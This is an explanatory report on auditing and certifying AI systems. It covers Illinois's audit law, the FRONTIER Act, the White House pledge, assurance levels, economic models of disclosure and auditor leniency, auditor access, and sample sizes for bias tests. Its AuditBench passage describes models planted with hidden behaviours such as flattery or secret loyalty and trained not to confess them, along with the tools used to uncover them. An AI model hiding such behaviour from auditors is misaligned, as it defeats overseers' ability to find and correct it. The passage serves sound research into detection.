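Certifying behaviour has the opposite weakness. A test could establish how often one version of the tool selected older people from one set of applications, but an update next month could change that rate. A good management process gives some reason to expect the vendor to test the new version too, but the process is a Potemkin attribute, so customers depend on the certifier to check it. An employer would do best to ask for both a certificate for the process and recent test results for the version it plans to use.

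EU law may make this distinction more important. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published their first standard for the AI Act, which covers how developers of high-risk systems organise and document quality control. CEPA says that once the Commission recognises the standard, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the act. Because the standard concerns a process, this presumption will not show that a particular tool treats people equally.

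### Illinois: an annual compliance audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and New York. From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

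The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May before the final votes, shows how the drafters meant the audit to work. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The amendment does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. The auditor's report states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any important deviations and recommends improvements. Under this text, even state officials receive a redacted copy.

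Auditors mainly check the developer against its own safety framework, which the law requires it to write, publish and follow. The law prescribes the framework's topics but mostly lets the developer choose the risk thresholds and safeguards. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework, though the audit would still catch a company that published an impressive framework and ignored it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

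### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would require a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with an explicit right of access to staff and systems. It would also require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, for an adequacy check. This would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

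At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to say so within a week. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Developers that broke the rules could face fines of $1 million per violation per day.

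The criterion would be the hardest part, because two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. The bill defines "acceptable" mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much less specific than the criteria Lam and colleagues recommend. The department would set minimum requirements for assessments, but licence applicants would propose their own methods. King sees this as a strength, because verifiers could update their methods as the technology changed.

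King also expects verifiers to compete on reputation, since no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. But developers may also prefer a verifier that is easy to satisfy. The bill's main protection against this is that a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. King supports the bill but notes a gap in its scope, because a company that spent far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue would not count as "very large".

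### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and oversight by a board committee. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

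Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January, so they may hire auditors a month before settling what the auditors should measure the controls against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

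The pledge could still lead to useful audits, because a company can give its auditor more access than any law requires. But outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has done so unless the company publishes the audit's terms and findings.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief audit from a thorough one. The level measures the strength of the evidence rather than the quality of the company's practices, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

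| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some with safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
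| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
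| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several separate teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results, but probably not determined deception. At AAL-3, the auditor could detect most concealment. Brundage and colleagues developed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

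They considered AAL-1 already possible and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might benefit from greater demand for audits. But the estimated audit costs would be tiny for companies that spend billions on development, so price alone is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

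None of the American schemes specifies an assurance level. In Illinois, a brief document review and a six-month investigation could both lead to the statement that a company "substantially complied". Readers could tell them apart only by the report's description of its methods, if the company had not redacted it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have roughly the access and continuity of AAL-3, but they would not meet its independence rule if the developers who hired them also paid them, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors at that level to be funded by someone else. Under the White House pledge, an auditor who starts at the end of December will have about a month before the target date for the board meeting, which is enough time for an AAL-1 audit at most.

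### Are there any standards or auditors to rely on?

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that the bill's mandatory audits of frontier models could not be carried out. The bill required audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". NetChoice, a trade association that lobbies for free enterprise online, says that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, and that there are no certified auditors or agreed method either. It argues that developers would therefore risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible. It also says that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" are too vague to audit, because it is unclear whether a human must review every decision or every tenth one. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to study first whether anyone could meet it.

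The law's supporters have mostly replied in general terms. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. This is a reason to act early, but it does not identify who would do the audits. King, defending the federal bill, gives a more practical answer. He argues that a legal requirement creates a market, which would attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from government safety institutes. OpenAI, which would have to undergo the Illinois audits, endorsed the law, so at least one large developer seems to think they are possible.

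NetChoice is right that the profession is immature. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors, and they admit that an AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. But NetChoice exaggerates in saying that the audits have nothing to measure against. Lam and colleagues derived workable criteria from the text of New York's hiring law, and an auditor in Illinois can derive criteria in a similar way from the statute and the developer's published framework. There is still no agreement on how much evidence is enough. This would be a more serious problem for an adequacy check, where the auditor also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

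Because verifiers are scarce, the FRONTIER Act would not require the largest developers to use one until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed a verifier with the capacity to do the work. Illinois chose a fixed date instead, which gives potential auditors a reason to prepare, but developers may be unable to comply if too few auditors are ready by 2028.

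## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and certificates

Economists have modelled hidden quality since 1970, mostly with used cars, bonds and consumer goods in mind. Their models help explain when sellers will volunteer honest information and why a certifier may profit from revealing less than it knows.

### A market where only sellers know the quality

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that hidden quality can destroy a market even when every possible sale would benefit both sides. His example was second-hand cars, but the argument also applies to hiring tools. Suppose the quality of tools, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the vendor knows its tool's q. A vendor will sell at any price above q, and the tool is worth 1.5q to an employer. If everyone could see q, every tool would sell, at an average combined gain of 25.

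Now suppose that employers know only the average quality of the tools on offer. At a price of 80, vendors whose tools are worth more than 80 to them stay away. The remaining tools average 40, which employers value at 60, so employers won't pay 80. If the price falls to 60, more vendors leave, the average drops to 30 and employers will pay only 45. No tool sells at any price, because employers always value the average tool on offer at less than the price. At any price p up to 100, the average quality is p/2, which employers value at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Above 100, every vendor would sell, but employers value the average tool at only 75.

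The problem here arises because vendors know more about quality than employers do. Akerlof noted that trade survives if both sides have the same estimate of quality. If vendors knew as little as employers, they would value each tool at the average of 50, employers would value it at 75, and every tool would sell. Hiring tools can therefore sell well even when nobody has tested them, so strong sales are not evidence of testing.

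An accurate certificate brings back part of the market. Suppose an inspector can certify q exactly for a fee of 20, and employers compete for certified tools until the price reaches 1.5q. A vendor that buys a certificate is left with 1.5q − 20. This is at least as much as the tool is worth to the vendor when

1.5q − 20 ≥ q, or q ≥ 40.

Vendors with tools of 40 or better therefore buy certificates and sell. Below 40 there is still no trade, because the average uncertified tool is again worth less than its price. The average gain across all tools is 9 instead of 25. Spending on certificates accounts for 12 of the 16 lost, and missed sales account for the other 4.

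The result depends heavily on the fee. At a fee of 5, all vendors with tools of 10 or better would buy certificates. If the inspector had no competitors and each inspection cost it 20, it would make the most profit by charging 35, and only tools of 70 or better would return to the market. Akerlof expected private institutions to develop around such problems, and warned that they could become concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own".

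### Why silence should give bad sellers away

Sellers who can prove their claims cheaply may not need a certifier. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even without competitors.

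Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five vendors test their tools and find accuracy scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 70, so the vendors with 90 and 80 publish. The other three average 60, so the vendor with 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 55, so the vendor with 60 publishes. Only the vendor with 50 is still silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it scored lowest.

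Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer does best to treat anything missing with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, many of them strong, including that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If unravelling worked reliably, lawmakers would need to ban only false claims, and compulsory model cards would be a waste of money.

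### Why sellers stay silent anyway

Because disclosure costs money, some sellers stay silent. In a simple example, sellers get nothing for an unsold product, which is roughly the position of a software firm with one more copy to sell, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100. If it costs 20 to publish a result that buyers can check, sellers below 40 don't publish. Their products average 20, so buyers pay 20 for them. A seller at exactly 40 would get 40 by publishing but keep only 20 after the cost, the same as by staying silent. Dranove and Jin note that if cost is the only obstacle to disclosure, making it compulsory is excessive, because the information costs society more than it is worth.

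Buyers may also fail to notice what a seller leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran experiments in which one player knew a fact and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. Employers don't choose hiring tools often and may never learn how good the rejected applicants were, so they are unlikely to get the feedback that would make them more suspicious.

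Legal risk also discourages disclosure. A published bias test can become evidence in a discrimination claim, so even a vendor with fairly good results may prefer not to publish them. The same motive may contribute to employers' silence under New York City's hiring law. A seller with a good result today may also worry that publishing it will oblige it to publish a worse one next year. When many sellers with good results have such reasons to withhold them, buyers can no longer infer that a silent seller has bad results.

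Finally, a seller may have nothing to disclose. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers cannot tell a hidden failure from an inconclusive test. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace the general argument to Ronald Dye's 1985 work.

The effect can be large. Suppose only half of the sellers in the last example have a test result, and publishing is free. Silent sellers then include both those who never tested, whose quality averages 50, and those hiding a bad result. Buyers will pay about 41 for a silent seller's product, so every seller with a result below 41 hides it. If nine in ten sellers had a result, the cut-off would fall to 24.

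This argument fits AI well, because many developers have not run the tests that a buyer would want to see. It also suggests requiring every vendor to test for age bias, even if vendors may choose whether to publish the results. Buyers would then know that a vendor's silence was not due to a lack of testing. A duty to publish results without a duty to test could discourage testing, as in Dranove and Jin's example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all.

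Two competing sellers may also keep quiet because disclosure would start a price war. A whole industry may do the same if the facts would put customers off the product altogether. Dranove and Jin say this is why no cigarette maker wants to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand is less harmful than others. An AI vendor with a slightly biased tool could likewise hesitate to advertise that its rivals' tools are more biased.

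### What a certifier gains by revealing little

If sellers disclose too little, a certifier could disclose quality for them, but the certifier also wants to make a profit. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

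In the extreme case, a certificate carries no information. Suppose the same sellers get nothing for an unsold product. Without a certifier, buyers expect a quality of 50 and every seller earns 50. A certifier then offers a certificate for 49 to anybody who pays, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. Every seller with something to sell therefore pays 49, sells for 50 and keeps 1. Buyers know no more than before, and the certifier has taken nearly all of the sellers' income. Going without a badge that almost every vendor holds may likewise be expensive, even if the badge gives employers almost no information.

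Lizzeri's result depends on his assumptions. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that all the products in his market would have sold anyway, so better information could not create new sales. Lizzeri also assumes that the certifier charges one flat fee. Stahl and Strausz find that full information would be the certifier's most profitable choice if it could charge more for a better grade. Lizzeri himself shows that competition between certifiers can also lead to full disclosure.

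A certifier can reveal what the seller already knows, and it can run tests that tell even the seller something new. In the newest model, *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) find that a profit-seeking monopoly certifier fully reveals what the seller knows but tests too little, even if testing costs it nothing.

The certifier can reveal what a seller knows about its product through prices alone. It offers a menu of certificates at different prices, and everyone sees which one a seller picks. In one example, buyers would pay 0.25 for a product with a 50% chance of being good and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance. The certifier charges exactly those amounts and tests neither product. A seller that pays 0.64 can charge buyers 0.64, so no seller gains by choosing the certificate meant for a better or worse product. Informative tests would reduce the certifier's profits. If it offered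 one to weaker sellers, stronger sellers would want that cheaper certificate too, because they are more likely to pass. The certifier would then have to let stronger sellers keep more money so that they still chose the expensive certificate.

Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to produce new information. This is sound advice for AI, because developers are often unsure how their own systems will behave. The other half of the result is less likely to apply to AI, because it requires that buyers see exactly what each seller paid for certification, and audit fees are usually private.

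A regulator that wants the public to be as well informed as possible may still prefer a less detailed certificate. A mediocre seller has no reason to pay for an exact score that reveals its quality, but it may pay for a broad "pass" that it shares with better sellers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, argue that pass/fail labels can therefore inform the public better than exact scores, because more sellers take part. Asseyer and Weksler also conclude that a less precise certificate can leave the market better informed, because certifiers charge high fees for very precise ones and sell them to only some sellers.

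### Who should buy the certificate

Stahl and Strausz argue that sellers should pay for inspections, even though buyers are the ones who need the information. When sellers pay, buyers learn something even from a product without a certificate, because they can guess why its seller didn't apply. They learn nothing from the lack of an inspection if buyers are the ones who pay for it.

A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty about quality. Suppose a quarter of tools are good and worth 100 to an employer, and the rest are bad and worth 20. A good tool costs its vendor 50 to make, and a bad one costs nothing. If the certifier sells to vendors instead, every vendor with a good tool buys a certificate, no vendor with a bad tool does, and employers always know which kind they are buying.

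If employers buy the inspections, the certifier's most profitable fee is 20. Good vendors then ask 60 for their tools, and a third of the bad vendors do the same. Half of the tools at that price are good, so employers are as uncertain as possible. They pay for an inspection two-thirds of the time and otherwise buy without one, and half of those uninspected purchases are bad. A lower fee would leave employers less uncertain, but the certifier would earn less.

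Stahl and Strausz therefore favour certificates that sellers buy, unless a subsidy brings the price of inspection below its cost. But they assume the certifier is honest. They call the capture of certifiers a primary concern but leave it out because it depends on the details of each market. They also argue that a bad seller would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the fee. They are right about outright bribes, but their argument does not cover the more ordinary pressure on an auditor to please a client it hopes to keep.

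### Why auditors go easy on the companies that pay them

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a vendor and expects to lose the next five years' work if it fails the vendor's tool. Failing a tool that deserves to fail would then cost the auditor $500,000. If it passes the tool instead, there may be a 10% chance that someone exposes the false result, at a cost of $2 million in lost business and damages, so the expected cost is only $200,000. The auditor has a financial reason to be lenient unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in the Illinois bill, does not change this calculation, because the pressure comes from the risk of losing future contracts.

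Dranove and Jin describe the same conflict in bond ratings, where the companies that issue bonds choose the rating agency and pay it. They also explain why the usual remedies can fail:

- Reputation works slowly, because outsiders need a long time to tell an honest mistake from a favour. A certifier can build up trust with accurate reports and then exploit it. Some clients may even want a lenient certifier, as when car owners look for a garage known for easy emissions tests.
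- Competition gives sellers more certifiers to choose from, including more lenient ones.
- Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, because readers do not discount the advice enough and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate.
- Inspecting the inspectors helps, and some US motor vehicle departments send anonymous cars to test emissions garages. But somebody then has to check the people who do the checking.

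Dranove and Jin also consider separating certifiers from sellers altogether, with certifiers evaluating products without the sellers' consent and selling the ratings to buyers. Such certifiers may struggle to earn enough revenue, because people who haven't bought a rating can learn from the behaviour of those who have, for example by seeing a long queue outside a restaurant. A less drastic change is to let someone other than the auditee choose and pay the auditor. A trial of auditors' pay has since tested this idea.

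Letting vendors choose their auditors and which results to publish can produce misleading certificates even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor that can hire three auditors and publish only the best result will get an unsafe system through 14% of the time, and one that can hire ten will do so 40% of the time. A public register of all audits begun, including abandoned ones, would let buyers see how many attempts a pass had taken.

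The less a certificate reveals, the less a bad seller will pay to bribe the certifier for one, so a vague certificate could keep the certifier honest. But it could also leave vendors with little reason to improve. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that when sellers decide how much to invest in quality, they need informative certificates to make the investment worthwhile.

### What a pass is worth

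Bayes' rule shows how much auditors' leniency matters. Suppose 500 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and auditors pass 95% of the safe ones. The table compares auditors who pass 5% of the unsafe systems with auditors who pass 40%.

| | Strict auditors | Lenient auditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe systems that pass | 475 | 475 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 25 | 200 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is safe | 475/500 = 95% | 475/675 = 70% |
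| Chance that a system with a fail is unsafe | 475/500 = 95% | 300/325 = 92% |

A buyer sees the same certificate in both cases, but with lenient auditors, three in ten certified systems are unsafe. A fail remains almost as informative as before, because a lenient auditor rarely fails a safe system.

The value of a pass also depends on what share of the systems that applied were safe. If 900 of the 1,000 had been safe, the lenient auditors would have passed 855 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, so about 96% of the systems that passed would be safe. An audit firm could therefore point to very few failures among its certified clients just because most of them were already safe. To interpret a pass, a buyer needs to know how often the auditor passes unsafe systems and roughly what share of applicants are unsafe, but certificates normally include neither figure.

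Lenient auditors also hurt vendors of safe systems. If a safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and an unsafe one is worth nothing, a pass from the strict auditors raises a system's expected value from 50 to 95, but a pass from the lenient ones raises it only to 70. Vendors of safe systems therefore have less reason to pay for a lenient audit, while vendors of unsafe systems have a much better chance of profiting from one.

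Sellers as a group may still not want accurate certificates. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran laboratory markets in which two competing sellers earned more when certificates contained random errors than when they were accurate. The difference was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100. If two products are equally good, accurate certificates show this and the sellers have to compete on price. Random errors can make one product look better, which reduces price competition.

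### Accurate certificates and useful ones

Cihon and colleagues use the term symbol-substance coupling for how closely a certificate (the symbol) matches whether the system meets the criteria (the substance). One measure of it is the share of unsafe systems that pass. The coupling is also looser when systems that meet the criteria are wrongly failed. Ethics washing is an example of loose coupling, because a company claims principles that it does not enforce.

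Cihon and colleagues recommend that failing an assessment should seriously hurt the applicant's reputation or sales, so that companies change their practices before they apply. They also warn against making assessments too onerous, because companies that meet the criteria may decline to take part. These aims can conflict, because more thorough checks catch more unsafe systems but also make the certificate more expensive. In the first example, a higher fee kept decent tools out of the market.

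Cihon and colleagues use a separate term, means-ends coupling, for the link between a certificate's criteria and its purpose. Suppose one in five systems that meet the criteria is still unsafe in practice, and all systems that don't meet them are unsafe. Then even with the strict auditors, only 76% of the systems that pass would be safe, instead of 95%. Criteria can fail to serve their purpose because they are too rigid, as when a rule requires developers to use a particular diverse dataset after a better one has appeared. They can also shift the harm elsewhere, as when a performance standard leads developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy.

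### Where the models fit AI badly

Information asymmetry is more likely to lower the quality of AI tools than to drive good vendors out of the market. Akerlof's used-car market collapses because owners of good cars can keep them. A software vendor gains nothing by refusing to sell another copy, so good vendors are unlikely to withdraw, and the market for AI has not collapsed. But if buyers cannot tell a well-tested tool from an untested one, a vendor that spends a year on testing gets the same price as one that does no testing.

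Most of the models also treat quality as a fixed number. AI systems have many qualities, and these can change with every update or new use. Dranove and Jin note that when sellers must disclose one dimension, they may invest in it and neglect the others. A vendor that has to publish selection rates by ethnicity could focus on those and do less about differences by age.

The most serious mismatch is that in all these models the buyer suffers from poor quality and will therefore pay for something better, whereas a hiring tool can harm applicants, who neither buy nor choose it. When Stahl and Strausz compare the welfare effects of their two schemes, they count only the gains of people in the market.

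In the first example, a tool with a quality of 60 sells only with a certificate, and the vendor and employer together gain 30 from the sale, or 10 after the fee. If the tool wrongly rejects older applicants and they lose 25 as a result, the sale leaves people worse off by 15 overall. Unravelling also fails if employers will not pay extra for a tool that treats older applicants fairly. The vendor of a fair tool then gains nothing by proving it, so nobody can infer from a vendor's silence whether its tool is fair.

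Liability can make the price reflect the harm. If the employer expected to pay the 25 in damages, it would offer only 65 for the tool instead of 90. After the fee, the vendor would be left with 45, less than the 60 at which it values the tool, so it would not sell. But this works only if the employer can learn about the bias beforehand and the applicants can prove it afterwards. Liability also fails for catastrophes so large that the company responsible could not pay for them.

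## What an auditor can establish from different kinds of access

An auditor's chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system depends partly on what the developer lets the auditor examine. An auditor who can only try a hiring tool as a customer will miss problems that are obvious from the vendor's test logs. But deeper access costs more and carries security risks, and auditors can answer some important questions without it by running many ordinary tests.

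### The ladder of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question that the rung below leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | What any customer can use | (lowest rung) Does the tool make obvious mistakes in ordinary use? |
| Black-box queries | Permission to send many inputs of the auditor's choice | Across thousands of otherwise identical CVs, how much does an earlier graduation year lower the score? |
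| White-box inspection | The model's internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Does the model work out applicants' ages from other details? |
| Training data and records | Datasets, code, test logs and internal reports | Did the tool fail a bias test before launch? |
| Staff interviews | Answers from the people who built and sold the tool | Why did the vendor lower the shortlist mark, if nobody wrote the reason down? |

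An auditor who can use only the public product can find the faults that customers regularly run into. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do and that usage limits may prevent the auditor from running enough tests.

With black-box access, an auditor can test a model at scale, often before release. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor needs at least this much access. Developers can produce very different models from the same training data, so an auditor who reads every file but never queries the finished model cannot tell how it behaves. The paper compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box testing reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the test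 after the developer redesigns the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) stresses the limits of tests that rely only on queries. An auditor can use queries to show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

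In one of Casper and colleagues' examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal numbers whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than sample conversations. An auditor could look for applicants' ages inside a hiring tool in the same way. Finding them would prove less than failing to find them, because the tool might infer an applicant's age without using it.

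Training data and records can reveal where a problem came from. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts with a formula that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did the company's own data scientists find that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

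Interviews help where records are missing or do not match what people did. Verma and colleagues note that the law may require external auditors to interview the people involved. Staff can misremember or be evasive, so auditors still need to check their answers against any existing records.

The level of access an auditor needs depends on the question. Cen and Alur doubt that comparing selection rates requires more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. They agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, both of which can matter a great deal in court.

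### Time and background information

Charnock and colleagues count time and background information as part of access. They propose three access levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box inspection with comprehensive information. These levels describe what the auditor receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves. They suggest that the lowest access level might suit a minor update and the highest a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor.

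Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, got about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Even with deep access, they may therefore find only obvious problems.

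### Does deeper access find more?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 language models. When asked, the models rarely disclosed these behaviours. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With an ordinary chat interface, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of its attempts.

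The best tool raised the investigator's overall success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model then continued as plain text. White-box tools did worse overall, though they helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%.

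These results do not refute Casper and colleagues. The investigator was a small AI model with a limited budget, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. A skilled human or a stronger AI might do better with the same tools. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an audit was thorough just because the auditor had white-box access. Even with the best tool, the investigator was wrong in 42% of its attempts, so a clean report from one such investigation would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden problems.

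### How many people a bias test needs

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones in the long run, which puts it right at the limit of the four-fifths rule. An auditor who sees only a sample of applicants may miss the difference by chance. The usual approach is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (5% significance) and to aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

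n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. With only 100 people per group, the auditor would miss the difference about 70% of the time. Smaller gaps need far larger samples. Telling 45% from 50% takes about 1,560 people per group, and telling 49% from 50% takes about 39,000. These calculations assume the auditor knows each applicant's age, which the vendor may not have recorded.

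Small samples can even mislead an auditor about which group a model disadvantages. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The model put Black people at a disadvantage of seven percentage points. But White people appeared to be the disadvantaged group in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and in a quarter of samples of 500.

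Zaccour and colleagues also found that auditors can be misled if the data they run through the model lacks one important detail about each person. Totals for each group were more dependable, even with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the totals remained reliable under strong privacy protection. An auditor who only wants to compare groups may therefore not need individual records, provided the totals are reported honestly.

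A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that a tool is fair. Suppose an audit covers 100 applicants from each of two age groups, and the tool selects 50 from each. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of younger applicants to 14 in favour of older ones. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies would pass it, but the same data would not be enough if the vendor had to prove that the gap was below 10 points.

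Cen and Alur compare the auditor's initial presumption to the burden of proof in court. If the auditor presumes compliance, the vendor has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample is unlikely to prove a violation. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, a vendor with a fair tool has a reason to provide more data.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at 5% significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tool treats everyone equally. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, but they then need more data to find real differences.

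### What a clean result says about rare failures

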